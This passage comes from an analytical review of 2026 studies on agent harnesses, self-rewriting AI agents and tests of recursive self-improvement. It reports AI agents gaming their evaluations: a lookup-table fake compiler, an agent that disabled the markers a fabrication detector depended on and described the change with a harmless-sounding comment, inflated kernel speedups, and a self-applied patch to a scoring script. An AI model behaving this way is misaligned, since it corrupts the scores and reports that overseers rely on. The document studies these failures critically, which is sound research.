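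On bug fixing, the benefit of an elaborate harness has shrunk. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared elaborate harnesses with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal one that mainly lets the model run commands. On SWE-bench Verified, the elaborate harness OpenHands scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. This is partly because Claude 4 Sonnet left fewer bugs to fix, but OpenHands also eliminated a smaller share of the remaining failures, 16% compared with 29% for the older model.

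The same study found the opposite on ProgramBench, where an agent must recreate a whole program from scratch. Only the newest models consistently benefited from the elaborate harness OpenCode, which raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that bug fixing follows a fairly fixed procedure, which models may have practiced in training, while ProgramBench leaves more for the harness to organize.

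An experiment on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use, also contradicts the idea that harnesses matter less for strong models. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) summarizes this work by Starace, who compared three harnesses with five models. Starace had predicted that better models would be less sensitive to the choice of harness, but at the harder level, the most capable model gained the most. The choice of harness changed a single model's score by up to 28 points.

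Results are similarly mixed for harnesses that AI systems rewrote. In *HarnessX* (2026), the weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained 44.0 points on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, while GPT-5.4 gained 20.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2. On the customer-service benchmark τ³-Bench, GPT-5.4 gained 14.5 points, but Qwen3.5-9B gained only 1.1 because it started at 93.5%.

A very weak model may be unable to use a better harness. In the bug-fixing experiment in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), the mid-sized Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points from rewritten harnesses, while the smaller Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Opus had little left to gain, and weak models often failed to load the harness's instructions and other aids.

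These findings fit together if a harness helps most on tasks just beyond what the model can do without it. The gain on any one benchmark would then shrink as models improve, but new gains would appear on harder tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that harnesses are here to stay, because they have grown more complex as models have improved and because automatic rewriting still adds more than ten points with frontier models. The growing complexity is weak evidence, since developers may keep parts that no longer help. The measured gains are more convincing, though getting them may require a new search for each generation of models.

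AIDE₈₅'s search policy and short prompts deal with limits on money and context, so they may remain useful longer than its reminders to the model. But a method of saving context that works for one kind of task can lower performance on another. When Hu and colleagues added context compression to the minimal harness on ProgramBench, it cut prompt text by 54% and 77% for the two models but lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points. The agents probably lost details of the program's requirements that they needed later.

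A harness that lets a small model beat a large one on average may still leave the small model's limits largely in place. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, had a coding agent optimize a harness for GPT-OSS-20B, then compared that model with the larger GPT-OSS-120B in the original harness. They measured pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. On a legal benchmark where the model has to predict the charges in a case, the small model led by 16 points with one attempt but trailed by four points with 64.

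The new harness mostly made the small model more reliable on cases it could already solve occasionally. With it, the model solved 56 of the 100 cases at least once, including 49 that it had also solved with the original harness. When Kim and colleagues reused the new harness on three other classification datasets, it scored slightly higher than the original on two with one attempt, but lower on all three with 64 attempts.

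A harness can help a model answer more questions when it supplies new information. One question in the study asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. The optimized harness searched for the name it had just found, and the model answered correctly 122 times. But across the hard questions in that benchmark, the model solved 71% to 73% in 128 attempts with the optimized harnesses and 71% with the original. A model four times its size solved 78%. Srikanth and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash and Fable 5 only at $20 per run, so with a larger budget for both, Fable 5 might still outperform the cheaper model, even in the basic harness.

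## When the agent games or changes its own test

A gain that carries over to new tasks is unlikely to come from reward hacking, because a trick that works on one evaluator usually fails on another. But the outer loop selects versions using only its own evaluator's score, before anyone runs them on new tasks. If a rewrite raises that score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, the loop keeps it just as it would keep a real improvement.

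### How a cheat gets passed on

An exploit adds another term to the grade:

g(a) = J(a) + f(a) + e(a) + h(a)

As before, J(a) is the agent's expected score, f(a) is its advantage from suiting the selection tasks, and e(a) is luck. The new term, h(a), is what the agent gains by exploiting the evaluator. Grading a version many times averages out luck but not an exploit, which works every time. More grading only adds misleading evidence that the version is better, so it would pass even a strict statistical test.

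In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming jobs, with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combine those features. For one job, a C compiler, the agent first wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table, and wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE, which ran the search over programs, chose the lookup table over the genuine compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

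That cheat spoiled one program, but a cheat in an agent's harness can affect every task the agent works on, and later versions inherit it. It also blocks rewrites that remove it. Suppose an exploit adds 0.10 to the current version's grade, and a new version removes the exploit while making a real gain of 0.02. The new version's grade is 0.08 lower, so the loop rejects it. As with lucky scores, an archive limits this damage but doesn't prevent it.

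In an earlier study included with SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues found that the problem grows as a search goes on. They asked three frontier models to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip. The share of tasks with an apparent speedup exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Zhao and colleagues think the early steps find most of the real gains and later steps build on exploits. The models were editing kernels, not their own harnesses, so this is only indirect evidence about an outer loop.

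They also had the model review its own work for signs of reward hacking. When it did so after every apparent improvement, the share of kernel tasks with reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On algorithm contests, the same review raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare in SpecBench. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues also count this as reward hacking, which stretches the term, since the agent may have lacked the skill to do better. Either way, a loop that uses only the visible tests would give the faulty code a high score.

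### The detector that lost its markers

Zhang and colleagues found that a self-modifying agent had disabled a detector. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, they tried to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from inventing tool results. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its output as plain text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

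The detector relied on special markers that the harness wrote into the log whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. Each version attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it earned one point if the log contained no invented tool calls and, only then, a second point if it used tools in every call to the model. A version's score was its average over the three tasks.

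Over 150 iterations, the two best versions scored 1.67 and 2.0. In the lineage that reached 1.67, the agent first improved its records of tool use so it could recognize invented calls. It then tried several remedies, such as deleting a supposed tool result if no tool had run. The model could still invent results, but this remedy kept them out of the output.

The version with the perfect score appeared after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them, so the detector would find nothing even if the model was still inventing results. A comment in the new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like routine tidying. The change may have been meant that way, but the loop rewards it whatever the reason.

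Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it edited its code. They found gaming was more frequent when the agent could see these functions, so hiding them probably helped. But although the agent couldn't reach the evaluator, it could edit the harness, which included the code that wrote the markers the evaluator depended on. A rule that returned the highest-scoring version would have returned this one. Zhang and colleagues discovered the problem by examining the change itself.

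### Less reward hacking in AIDE²

In AIDE², reward hacking became less common as the agent improved. Srikanth and colleagues measured it on GPU kernels, which the selection benchmark did not include. They used KernelBench, which times each kernel by itself on a fixed test input. A kernel can be fast on that input and still slow down or crash in real use, so they also tested the kernels in the training of a language model and two kinds of image model, for a total of 38 pairs of a kernel and a training setting. They gave each agent 20 steps per kernel and averaged the speedups over three runs.

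A pair counted as reward hacking if it met both of these conditions:

- The kernel's isolated speedup was more than 1.02×.
- Less than half of that speedup survived in training, or the kernel crashed there.

| Agent | Reward-hacking rate | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 55% | 21 of 38 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 39% | 15 of 38 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 32% | 12 of 38 |
| AIDE_human | 39% | 15 of 38 |

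The number fell by about nine pairs from AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about four pairs, so the decline is probably real. AIDE₈₅'s lead over AIDE_human is only three pairs and could easily be due to chance.

Srikanth and colleagues say they can't tell which rewrites caused the decline. One possible cause is AIDE₈₅'s reminder to the model that hidden data will decide the final score. Another is its new search policy, which may be less likely to keep refining one exploit.

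The loop never measured reward hacking on kernels, but its private scores penalized a similar problem: solutions that did well only on the public data. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector experiment had no second measure of this kind. This may explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop rewarded gaming while the other seems to have reduced it, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

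Under this criterion, an agent that never achieved an isolated speedup above 1.02× would have a reward-hacking rate of zero, so a falling rate could mean fewer apparent speedups as well as more real ones. The criterion also checks only for speed and crashes during training, so a kernel that stayed fast by calculating less precisely could pass even if the trained model was worse. Twenty steps is also a short run, given that Zhao and colleagues saw the gap widen up to step 100.

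It may also count honest work as reward hacking. In their earlier kernel study, Zhao and colleagues measured the speed of the whole training process, and Srikanth and colleagues may have done the same. Suppose a kernel takes up 20% of the training time. Making it twice as fast cuts the total time by 10%, a speedup of only 1.11×, so much less than half of the isolated speedup remains even though the kernel works perfectly. This would inflate all four agents' reward hacking rates, so the comparison between agents is more reliable than any single rate.

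### When is a change to the test a repair?

AIDE₈₅ also includes a small patch that changes how it was graded. One task in the selection benchmark had a scoring script that crashed on every test case if a solution failed any one of them. The patch prevents this, and the agent described it as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode".

Srikanth and colleagues regard the patch as a repair and note that AIDE² could have exploited the fault instead. That seems right, but the patch also gave AIDE₈₅ an advantage over versions without it. If the task has 50 test cases and a solution passes 49, the solution scores 0 under the faulty script and 0.98 under the patched one. On a benchmark of 20 tasks, that difference alone would raise the agent's grade by 0.049, about two thirds of the main run's gain. The true effect depends on the number of tasks and how often the script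 crashed, but part of the gain may reflect a fairer test rather than a better agent. The held-out benchmarks don't have this problem because they use different scoring code.

Whether such a patch is a repair depends on what the score was supposed to measure. In delivery route planning, a solution that handles 49 cases out of 50 is nearly as good as one that handles all of them. For a program that controls a medical device, one failure may be enough to reject it, and the designers might deliberately give no partial credit. The same patch would then be tampering. Reading the code isn't enough to tell which it is, because that depends on what the designers intended.

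The outer loop can't separate honest repairs from gaming either, because both raise the grade. The agent's own description of a change is weak evidence, since the comment on the missing markers sounded as harmless as the description of this patch. Someone who knows the purpose of the test can judge the change by reading it, if they notice it among all the others. They can also regrade every version with the new scoring, which removes the unfair advantage because all versions then face the same test. If only the version that made the change benefits, that is a reason for suspicion, though an honest repair can also help some versions more than others.

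### Evaluators that change along with the agents

Some researchers change the evaluator on purpose. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the same search rewrites both the agents and the evaluators that grade them. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving just to hold their own against other evolving species.

Changing the test is meant to keep it useful as the agent improves. Once every version does well on a fixed test, its scores can't be used to pick the best one. Iacob and colleagues ran into this with an agent that writes scientific papers and another that reviews them. With a fixed reviewer, the writer eventually had all 75 of its validation papers accepted, so the search could no longer separate better writers from worse ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, start from a related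 problem, that many real applications have no reliable metric at all.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search, but each version in its archive contains an evaluator as well as an agent that does the task. The evaluator changes in four steps:

1. **Freeze.** One evaluator grades all the task agents for a set period and can't change during it.
2. **Test challengers.** Meanwhile, the search produces new evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewers, these are real papers that people accepted or rejected.
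3. **Compare.** At a checkpoint, the program compares the challengers with the current evaluator. It uses a cautious estimate of each one's accuracy, the 5th percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), where S and F are the numbers of right and wrong answers. An evaluator with 8 right answers out of 10 gets about 0.53, while one with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73.
4. **Replace and erase.** If a challenger wins, it becomes the new frozen evaluator, and the program deletes every score that depended on the old one.

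The last step prevents the mixing of standards that AIDE₈₅'s patch introduced. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of the agents. Regrading costs money, so the checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4 and 8 evaluations, and continue doubling. Even with everything regraded at each checkpoint, the total would be at most twice the search budget.

The clearest gains were in paper writing. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best RQGM writer, compared with 21.8% for a writer from a similar search with fixed evaluators. An RQGM writer found at about the same search cost as the fixed-evaluator writer reached 38.8%. But individual reviewers accepted anywhere from 5% to 86% of the best writer's papers, and no human experts judged them, so the higher acceptance rate doesn't establish that the papers are better.

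On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the RQGM's best coding agent solved 82.1% of 28 held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the fixed-evaluator search. The evolving code reviewer probably contributed little to this two-task difference. Every reviewer before the final one accepted over 80% of the patches that failed the tests, and that agent appeared before the final reviewer took over. The gain may have come from changes to code that the coder and reviewer share, or from luck. The final reviewer accepted only 20.8% of failing patches, but it also rejected most of the correct ones.

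The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes its work as preliminary and says longer searches are needed to learn how far the method can scale.

### The risk of drift

If the evaluator can change, it and the agent may come to agree while both move away from the intended goal. A writing agent could develop a style that its reviewer scores highly, and the search could then favor reviewers that score that style even higher. To prevent this, a new evaluator has to do well on anchor examples that the writing agent had no part in.

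The results for mathematical proofs suggest the anchor may not fully prevent it. Iacob and colleagues had three AI graders mark proofs of 20 olympiad problems. The table shows the share of proofs each grader gave full marks.

| Agent that wrote the proofs | Existing grader | Grader from the fixed-evaluator search | Grader from the RQGM search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 55% | 55% | 55% |
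| From the fixed-evaluator search | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Best from the RQGM search | 40% | 45% | 60% |

The graders agree about the first two agents but disagree about the third, which received its highest marks from the grader that had evolved with it. The RQGM's agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for the hand-built one, but without the marks from its own grader, it averaged 4.03 against 4.08. The evolved grader may still be right, since it agreed with human marks more often than the other two did on a separate set of proofs. With only 20 problems, chance could also explain part of the disagreement. Human graders could resolve it by marking the disputed proofs.

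The mathematics gives only limited protection. Let Q(e) be evaluator e's true accuracy on the anchor, and suppose every estimate of it is within η of the truth. Then each replacement satisfies

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

With an η of 0.05, a new evaluator could be up to 10 percentage points worse than the old one, and these losses could add up over several replacements. Exact estimates would remove this risk, but each new evaluator would then have to get at least one more anchor example right than the one it replaced, so an anchor of 100 equally weighted examples would allow at most 100 replacements. After that, the evaluator might still have weaknesses that the anchor doesn't test, and the search wouldn't reward fixing them.

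Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets the evaluators drift, while a good one keeps them accurate but limits them to distinctions it already contains. The fixed anchor therefore replaces the test as the limit on improvement. In a blog post, *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), they propose adding other goals and using the anchor only to stop the evaluator from straying too far.

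Their first attempt dealt with reviewers that were too lenient toward AI-written papers. One accepted these papers at up to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Each time a reviewer was replaced, the program collected the AI-written papers it had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, about 30%. It judged 80% of the human-written papers correctly, compared with 88% for the best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. But the reward didn't depend on the quality of the AI-written papers. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and no human reviewers had read the AI-written ones.

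## Does an improved agent improve itself better?

A fixed evaluator limits what a loop can reward. Using the same agent for every rewrite also limits how well the loop can search, because that agent is no more skilled at the hundredth proposal than at the first, however good the agents under test have become. Progress can compound only if the improved agents are also better at rewriting agents.

### What "recursive" requires

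In the strong sense of the word, self-improvement is recursive if version n+1 is better than version n at producing version n+2. A fair comparison gives both versions the same code to work on and the same budget. Let Δ(R, s) be the expected improvement when rewriter R works on agent s with that budget. The condition is then

Δ(aₙ₊₁, aₙ₊₁) > Δ(aₙ, aₙ₊₁)

The test compares version n+1 rewriting its own code with its predecessor rewriting that same code. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly defines a recursive gain as an advance that lets the successor make either a larger improvement with the same resources or a comparable one with less work. The gains also have to continue along a sequence of systems.

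An agent can repeatedly improve by editing its own code without recursion, that is, without getting better at making the edits. Suppose an agent forecasts a bakery's bread sales and edits its own code. It adds a holiday calendar in January, a weather feed in February, and school term dates in March. Each edit improves its forecasts, but none helps it write code, so it is no better at editing itself in March than it was in January.

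In April, the agent writes a tool that replays last year's sales, so it can test an edit in a minute instead of waiting a week. The tool leaves that day's forecast unchanged but makes every later edit easier to get right. Of the four changes, only this one is recursive in the strong sense. It is also the only one a loop would discard if it kept only changes that raised the forecasting score.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can happen across a system of AI agents, people, evaluators and computers, even if no program edits itself, as long as the results of each cycle add to the capacity for the next.

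The score curve of a single run can't show whether the rewriter has improved. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) give the example of two agents, A and B, that have the same score. An early rewriter improves A by 0.1, and a later one improves B by 0.8. The later rewriter looks eight times as good, but B may simply have been easier to improve. A rewriter that is getting better can also look worse, because gains shrink near the top of a benchmark. Chen and colleagues prove that if each agent is only ever modified by one rewriter, more runs of the same kind can't separate these explanations. They propose a swap test, in which an earlier and a later rewriter each work on the same agent with the same budget.

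### AIDE²'s ignition test

AIDE²'s main run could not show recursion in the strong sense, because AIDE_human, whose own code never changed, wrote all 99 proposals. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a swap test, which they call the ignition test. They hypothesize that self-improvement will accelerate only if the discovered agents run the outer loop better than the agent that discovered them. They think a new agent should take over that loop only after passing this test.

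The test consisted of six runs of 50 steps each. All six started with AIDE₄₇, the best agent after 50 steps of the main run, as the agent to improve. AIDE₄₇ wrote the rewrites in three of the runs, so it was rewriting its own code, and AIDE_human wrote them in the other three.

The runs with AIDE₄₇ as the rewriter ended at an average grade of 0.780, and those with AIDE_human ended at 0.782. The average for AIDE₄₇ leveled off after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE_human. Srikanth and colleagues call the results inconclusive and say only that AIDE₄₇ did not do obviously worse than AIDE_human.

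Reaching the same grade in half the steps would be a recursive gain, if the difference is real. But luck has a large effect on this timing. The incumbent's grade is the highest so far, so if no rewrite were truly better, the last new high would be about equally likely to come at any of the 50 steps. One lucky late grade in one of the three runs can shift the point where the average levels off.

Three runs per rewriter are enough to detect only a very large difference. Even if all three of AIDE₄₇'s runs had finished above all three of AIDE_human's, the evidence would have been borderline, because two equally good rewriters would produce that result one time in 20.

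The number of runs needed depends on the difference d that one wants to detect and on the standard deviation σ of the final grades. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each rewriter needs about

n ≈ 16 (σ/d)²

runs. Suppose σ is 0.01. Detecting a difference of 0.01, roughly what one accepted rewrite added in the main run, would take 16 runs per rewriter. That makes 1,600 proposals in total, compared with 300 in the ignition test. At the main run's pace, they would take over four months if the runs followed one another. Confirming a difference as small as the observed 0.002 would take about 400 runs per rewriter. Weco would also have to test each run's final agent on held-out benchmarks, because the grades are partly due to lucky selection. Srikanth and colleagues consider such a study prohibitively expensive.

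Adding AIDE₀ to the ignition test as a third rewriter might give a clearer answer for less money. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE_human had practically the same score on FML-Bench, which limits an agent's steps as the ignition test does. If skill at research tasks carries over to rewriting agents, we would expect them to tie in the ignition test too. AIDE₀ scored much lower. Comparing it with AIDE₄₇ would show whether the loop had made its own line of agents better at rewriting, and that difference would probably be larger and easier to detect.

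The final scores may also be similar because of a ceiling. The main run finished at 0.778, close to both averages in the ignition test. If Gemini 3 Flash can't score much above 0.78 on these tasks within the dollar limit, even a much better rewriter would end with about the same score and differ only in how fast it got there.

Even a clear win for AIDE₄₇ would have shown only one recursive gain, because AIDE₄₇ did the rewriting for all 50 steps and none of its improved versions took over.

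### The Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed rewriter

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), each parent agent rewrites its own code, so better coding tools could help with later rewrites. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran the system again with a fixed rewriter. The first agent, which could edit only whole files, made all the changes to later agents. The archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed the same.

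| Result after 80 iterations | Parents rewrite themselves | First agent makes every change |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent on SWE-bench Verified | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Best agent on Polyglot (50 tasks) | 38.0% | 28.0% |
| New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench run) | 51.3% | 32.5% |
| Approximate cost of the SWE-bench run | $22,000 | $10,000 |

The share of working agents is the most direct evidence, because it measures success at rewriting rather than at benchmark tasks. Of the 80 new agents in each run, 41 worked in the full DGM run and 26 in the run with the fixed rewriter, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But the DGM run without an archive, in which agents also rewrote themselves, had the same 32.5% share as the fixed rewriter. Self-modification therefore doesn't raise the share by itself. It may help only if the system can go back to a good version after a bad rewrite.

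The scores are harder to interpret. As Chen and colleagues point out, such a comparison measures the value of letting the rewriter change over a whole run. It isn't a swap test, because the two runs soon work on different agents. One lucky change early in the DGM's run would have given all its later rewrites a better starting point. The Polyglot difference is unlikely to be ordinary variation between runs, since the DGM's repeat runs on that benchmark differed by much less. The DGM's SWE-bench run cost more partly because it produced stronger agents, which went through more tests and, as Zhang and colleagues found, also cost more to run.

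Zhang and colleagues say their design assumes that a higher score on a coding benchmark indicates better coding ability, and therefore a better ability to self-modify. This is plausible, since rewriting an agent is a coding task. But in both versions of the experiment, a separate model, o1, chose what to change, which may be harder than writing the code. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine study, an agent's score also only weakly predicted how good its descendants would be. The relationship would probably be closer if benchmark skill and rewriting skill were nearly the same.

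### Hyperagents: an editable rewriting procedure

The assumption that a better agent is also better at improving itself is much less plausible outside coding. An agent that gets better at judging scientific papers is not obviously better at editing code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) respond by making the rewriting procedure editable too.

A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work that the evaluator scores, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations left. It has to work out what went wrong by itself, whereas the DGM used o1 for this. The system, called DGM-H, keeps the DGM's archive.

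Zhang and colleagues used four kinds of task:

- **Coding:** the Polyglot exercises.
- **Paper review:** predicting whether a conference accepted a machine-learning paper.
- **Robot rewards:** writing the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot has to walk forward. In the final test, the agent has to write a new function that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible.
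- **Mathematics grading:** giving olympiad solutions the same marks as human experts. They kept this task for testing transfer.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, DGM-H improved its agent from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the DGM's. An editable procedure brought no clear advantage in coding, where the DGM's procedure already worked. The next table gives results on held-out tests for two other kinds of task, as medians of five runs.

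| System | Paper review (accuracy) | Robot rewards (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| DGM-H with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| DGM in its original form | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution built by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

DGM-H clearly beat the version with a fixed meta agent. It also scored higher than the hand-adapted DGM, but that difference was not statistically significant. Nobody rewrote DGM-H's instructions for the new tasks.

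The zeros exaggerate the gain in paper review. The initial agent scored 0.0 because the scoring code couldn't read the format of its answers. A later version that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so the gain in actual judgment is closer to 0.2 than to 0.7.

The meta agents also added tools for their own work. One recorded the scores of all earlier versions and calculated whether they were rising. Another kept written notes. The notes included a recommendation to combine the approaches of version 55, which had judged 63% of papers correctly but rejected too many good ones, and version 64, which had scored 61% with a better balance. When a later version accepted 94% of papers, the notes recorded which change had overcorrected. Like the bakery agent's replay tool, these tools don't judge papers, and they could help improve an agent for almost any task.

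### Does the rewriting skill transfer?

To measure rewriting skill separately, Zhang and colleagues let a meta agent M work on a task agent A for 50 iterations without changing M itself. They define

imp@50(M, A) = (test score of the best new task agent) − (test score of A)

where "best" means the highest score on separate validation tasks. They took hyperagents from the runs on paper review and robot rewards and moved them to mathematics grading. From each run they chose the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it most, giving less weight to distant descendants. For a gain of 0.10, a child counted for 0.06 and a grandchild for 0.036. This resembles the Huxley-Gödel Machine's ranking by descendants, though here it served only to pick agents for the transfer test.

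| Part taken from the earlier runs | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Chen and colleagues had objected that an earlier version of the experiment moved the task agent and the meta agent together, so the benefit could have come from the task agent. The November revision removes this problem by starting every run with the same task agent. Every run with an evolved meta agent gained more than every run with the original one, which would happen only once in 252 times if the two kinds of meta agent were equally good. The result of this swap test is clear, and it is better evidence of a recursive gain than either the ignition test or the DGM's fixed-rewriter run.

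However, the original meta agent was easy to beat. It had only its one-line instruction, and the initial task agent again scored 0.0 because of its output format. Much of the difference may come from whether a meta agent fixes this basic fault. A harder test would start both meta agents from a grader that already works. An evolved meta agent can improve such a grader. In a 200-iteration run that began with one built by people, DGM-H raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. But that run alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from the meta agent's earlier experience.

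The budgets were equal in iterations but not necessarily in money, since an evolved agent can make more model calls per iteration. The test also covers only part of the strong definition. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes between a better procedure for training a system and an improver that has become better at revising itself. In the transfer test, the meta agent improved task agents while its own code stayed fixed, so the result doesn't show that it would produce a better meta agent.

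A longer experiment let the meta agents keep changing. After 200 iterations on mathematics grading, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. The transferred skill gave the system a faster start, but there is no good evidence that it led to a better final agent. Zhang and colleagues report that progress in their experiments levels off within a few hundred iterations, perhaps because the tasks and the scoring never change.

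The agent could not change the language model, the evaluator, the tasks or the number of iterations. It could change the rule for choosing parents only in one side experiment, which started with random choice. In every run it wrote a rule much like UCB1, the bandit method that AIDE₈₅ uses to choose strategies. With the agent's rules, the average score over paper review and robot rewards was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment shows that an agent can write a sensible selection rule but not that the rule improves scores.

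### What the 2026 surveys conclude

A claim of strong recursion needs a test that gives an earlier and a later improvement procedure the same starting point and budget, but few researchers have run one. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claim that the improvement procedure itself got better, and 23 of the 26 report a related comparison. The new procedure did better in 22 of those comparisons, but only four studies met both conditions. Only 22% of the 90 studies tested the results of at least two full runs of the loop.

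An AI assistant did the first reading for this audit. When it disagreed with a human reader, a third reader nearly always agreed with the human. The count of four is more reliable than most of the figures because an independent human coder assessed all the comparisons between procedures.

One of the four studies is STOP, the early system that rewrote its own improver, with mixed results. MetaRSI had a more favorable result. It improved two copies of one system, one with the original procedure and the other with an updated procedure. With equal budgets and sealed test data, the original procedure added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

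To show that such gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over many rounds and find that the advantage keeps growing. Two studies in the audit come close. Both tested procedures from several successive rounds on the same starting system and got favorable results, but neither stated that the budgets were equal.

The surveys agree that the evidence falls well short of showing accelerating self-improvement. Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but only in limited settings. Zhang and colleagues go further, claiming that hyperagents improve their ability to improve and that these gains accumulate across runs. But they also say their results don't establish self-accelerating progress, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

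Surveys also disagree about what should count as recursive. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts a system as recursive if a change it keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. This standard is generous, since even a change that made the agent worse at rewriting itself would meet it. Mingguang Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in a survey of 1,250 papers also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, are much stricter. They reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external standard, and they find that nearly all the papers study something more limited. By their definition, AIDE² would still be "bounded self-refinement" even if AIDE₄₇ had won the ignition test, because its evaluator never changed.

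## What follows for the speed of AI development

Agents that improve other agents could speed up AI development even if they never become recursive in the strong sense. AIDE's tasks, such as training models and speeding up code, are also part of the work of building a new language model. A company with a better research agent can use it to build a better model, and that model can run the next research agent. The argument that this leads to faster and faster progress has four steps:

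1. Better harnesses make AI research cheaper.
2. Cheaper research leads to better models.
3. Better models lead to further gains.
4. These gains outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the limits on computing power.

### From a better harness to a better model

AIDE² is fairly good evidence that a better harness makes some research cheaper. On algorithm contests, Gemini 3 Flash in the evolved harness scored about as well with $5 per run as the much more expensive Fable 5 did in the basic harness with $20. But these tasks came with an automatic score. Research at an AI company also involves choosing questions and deciding which results to trust, and a better harness may not make that any cheaper. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

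1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computers with several processors, limits how much agents can speed up research if they speed up only part of it. If tasks with a clear score take up 40% of research time and agents do them four times as fast, research as a whole becomes only 1.43 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would make it no more than 1.67 times as fast.

The share of the work that agents can do may grow, however. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Agents are already good at much of this. The essay also reports that Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code with the company's model, Claude, that human review has become a bottleneck, which is an example of Amdahl's law.

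Cheaper research improves a model only if the findings are used to train it, since editing a harness doesn't change the model's weights. Karpathy's agent did this on a small scale, finding changes that made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Anthropic similarly asks each new Claude model to make the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. The speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speedups of real training.

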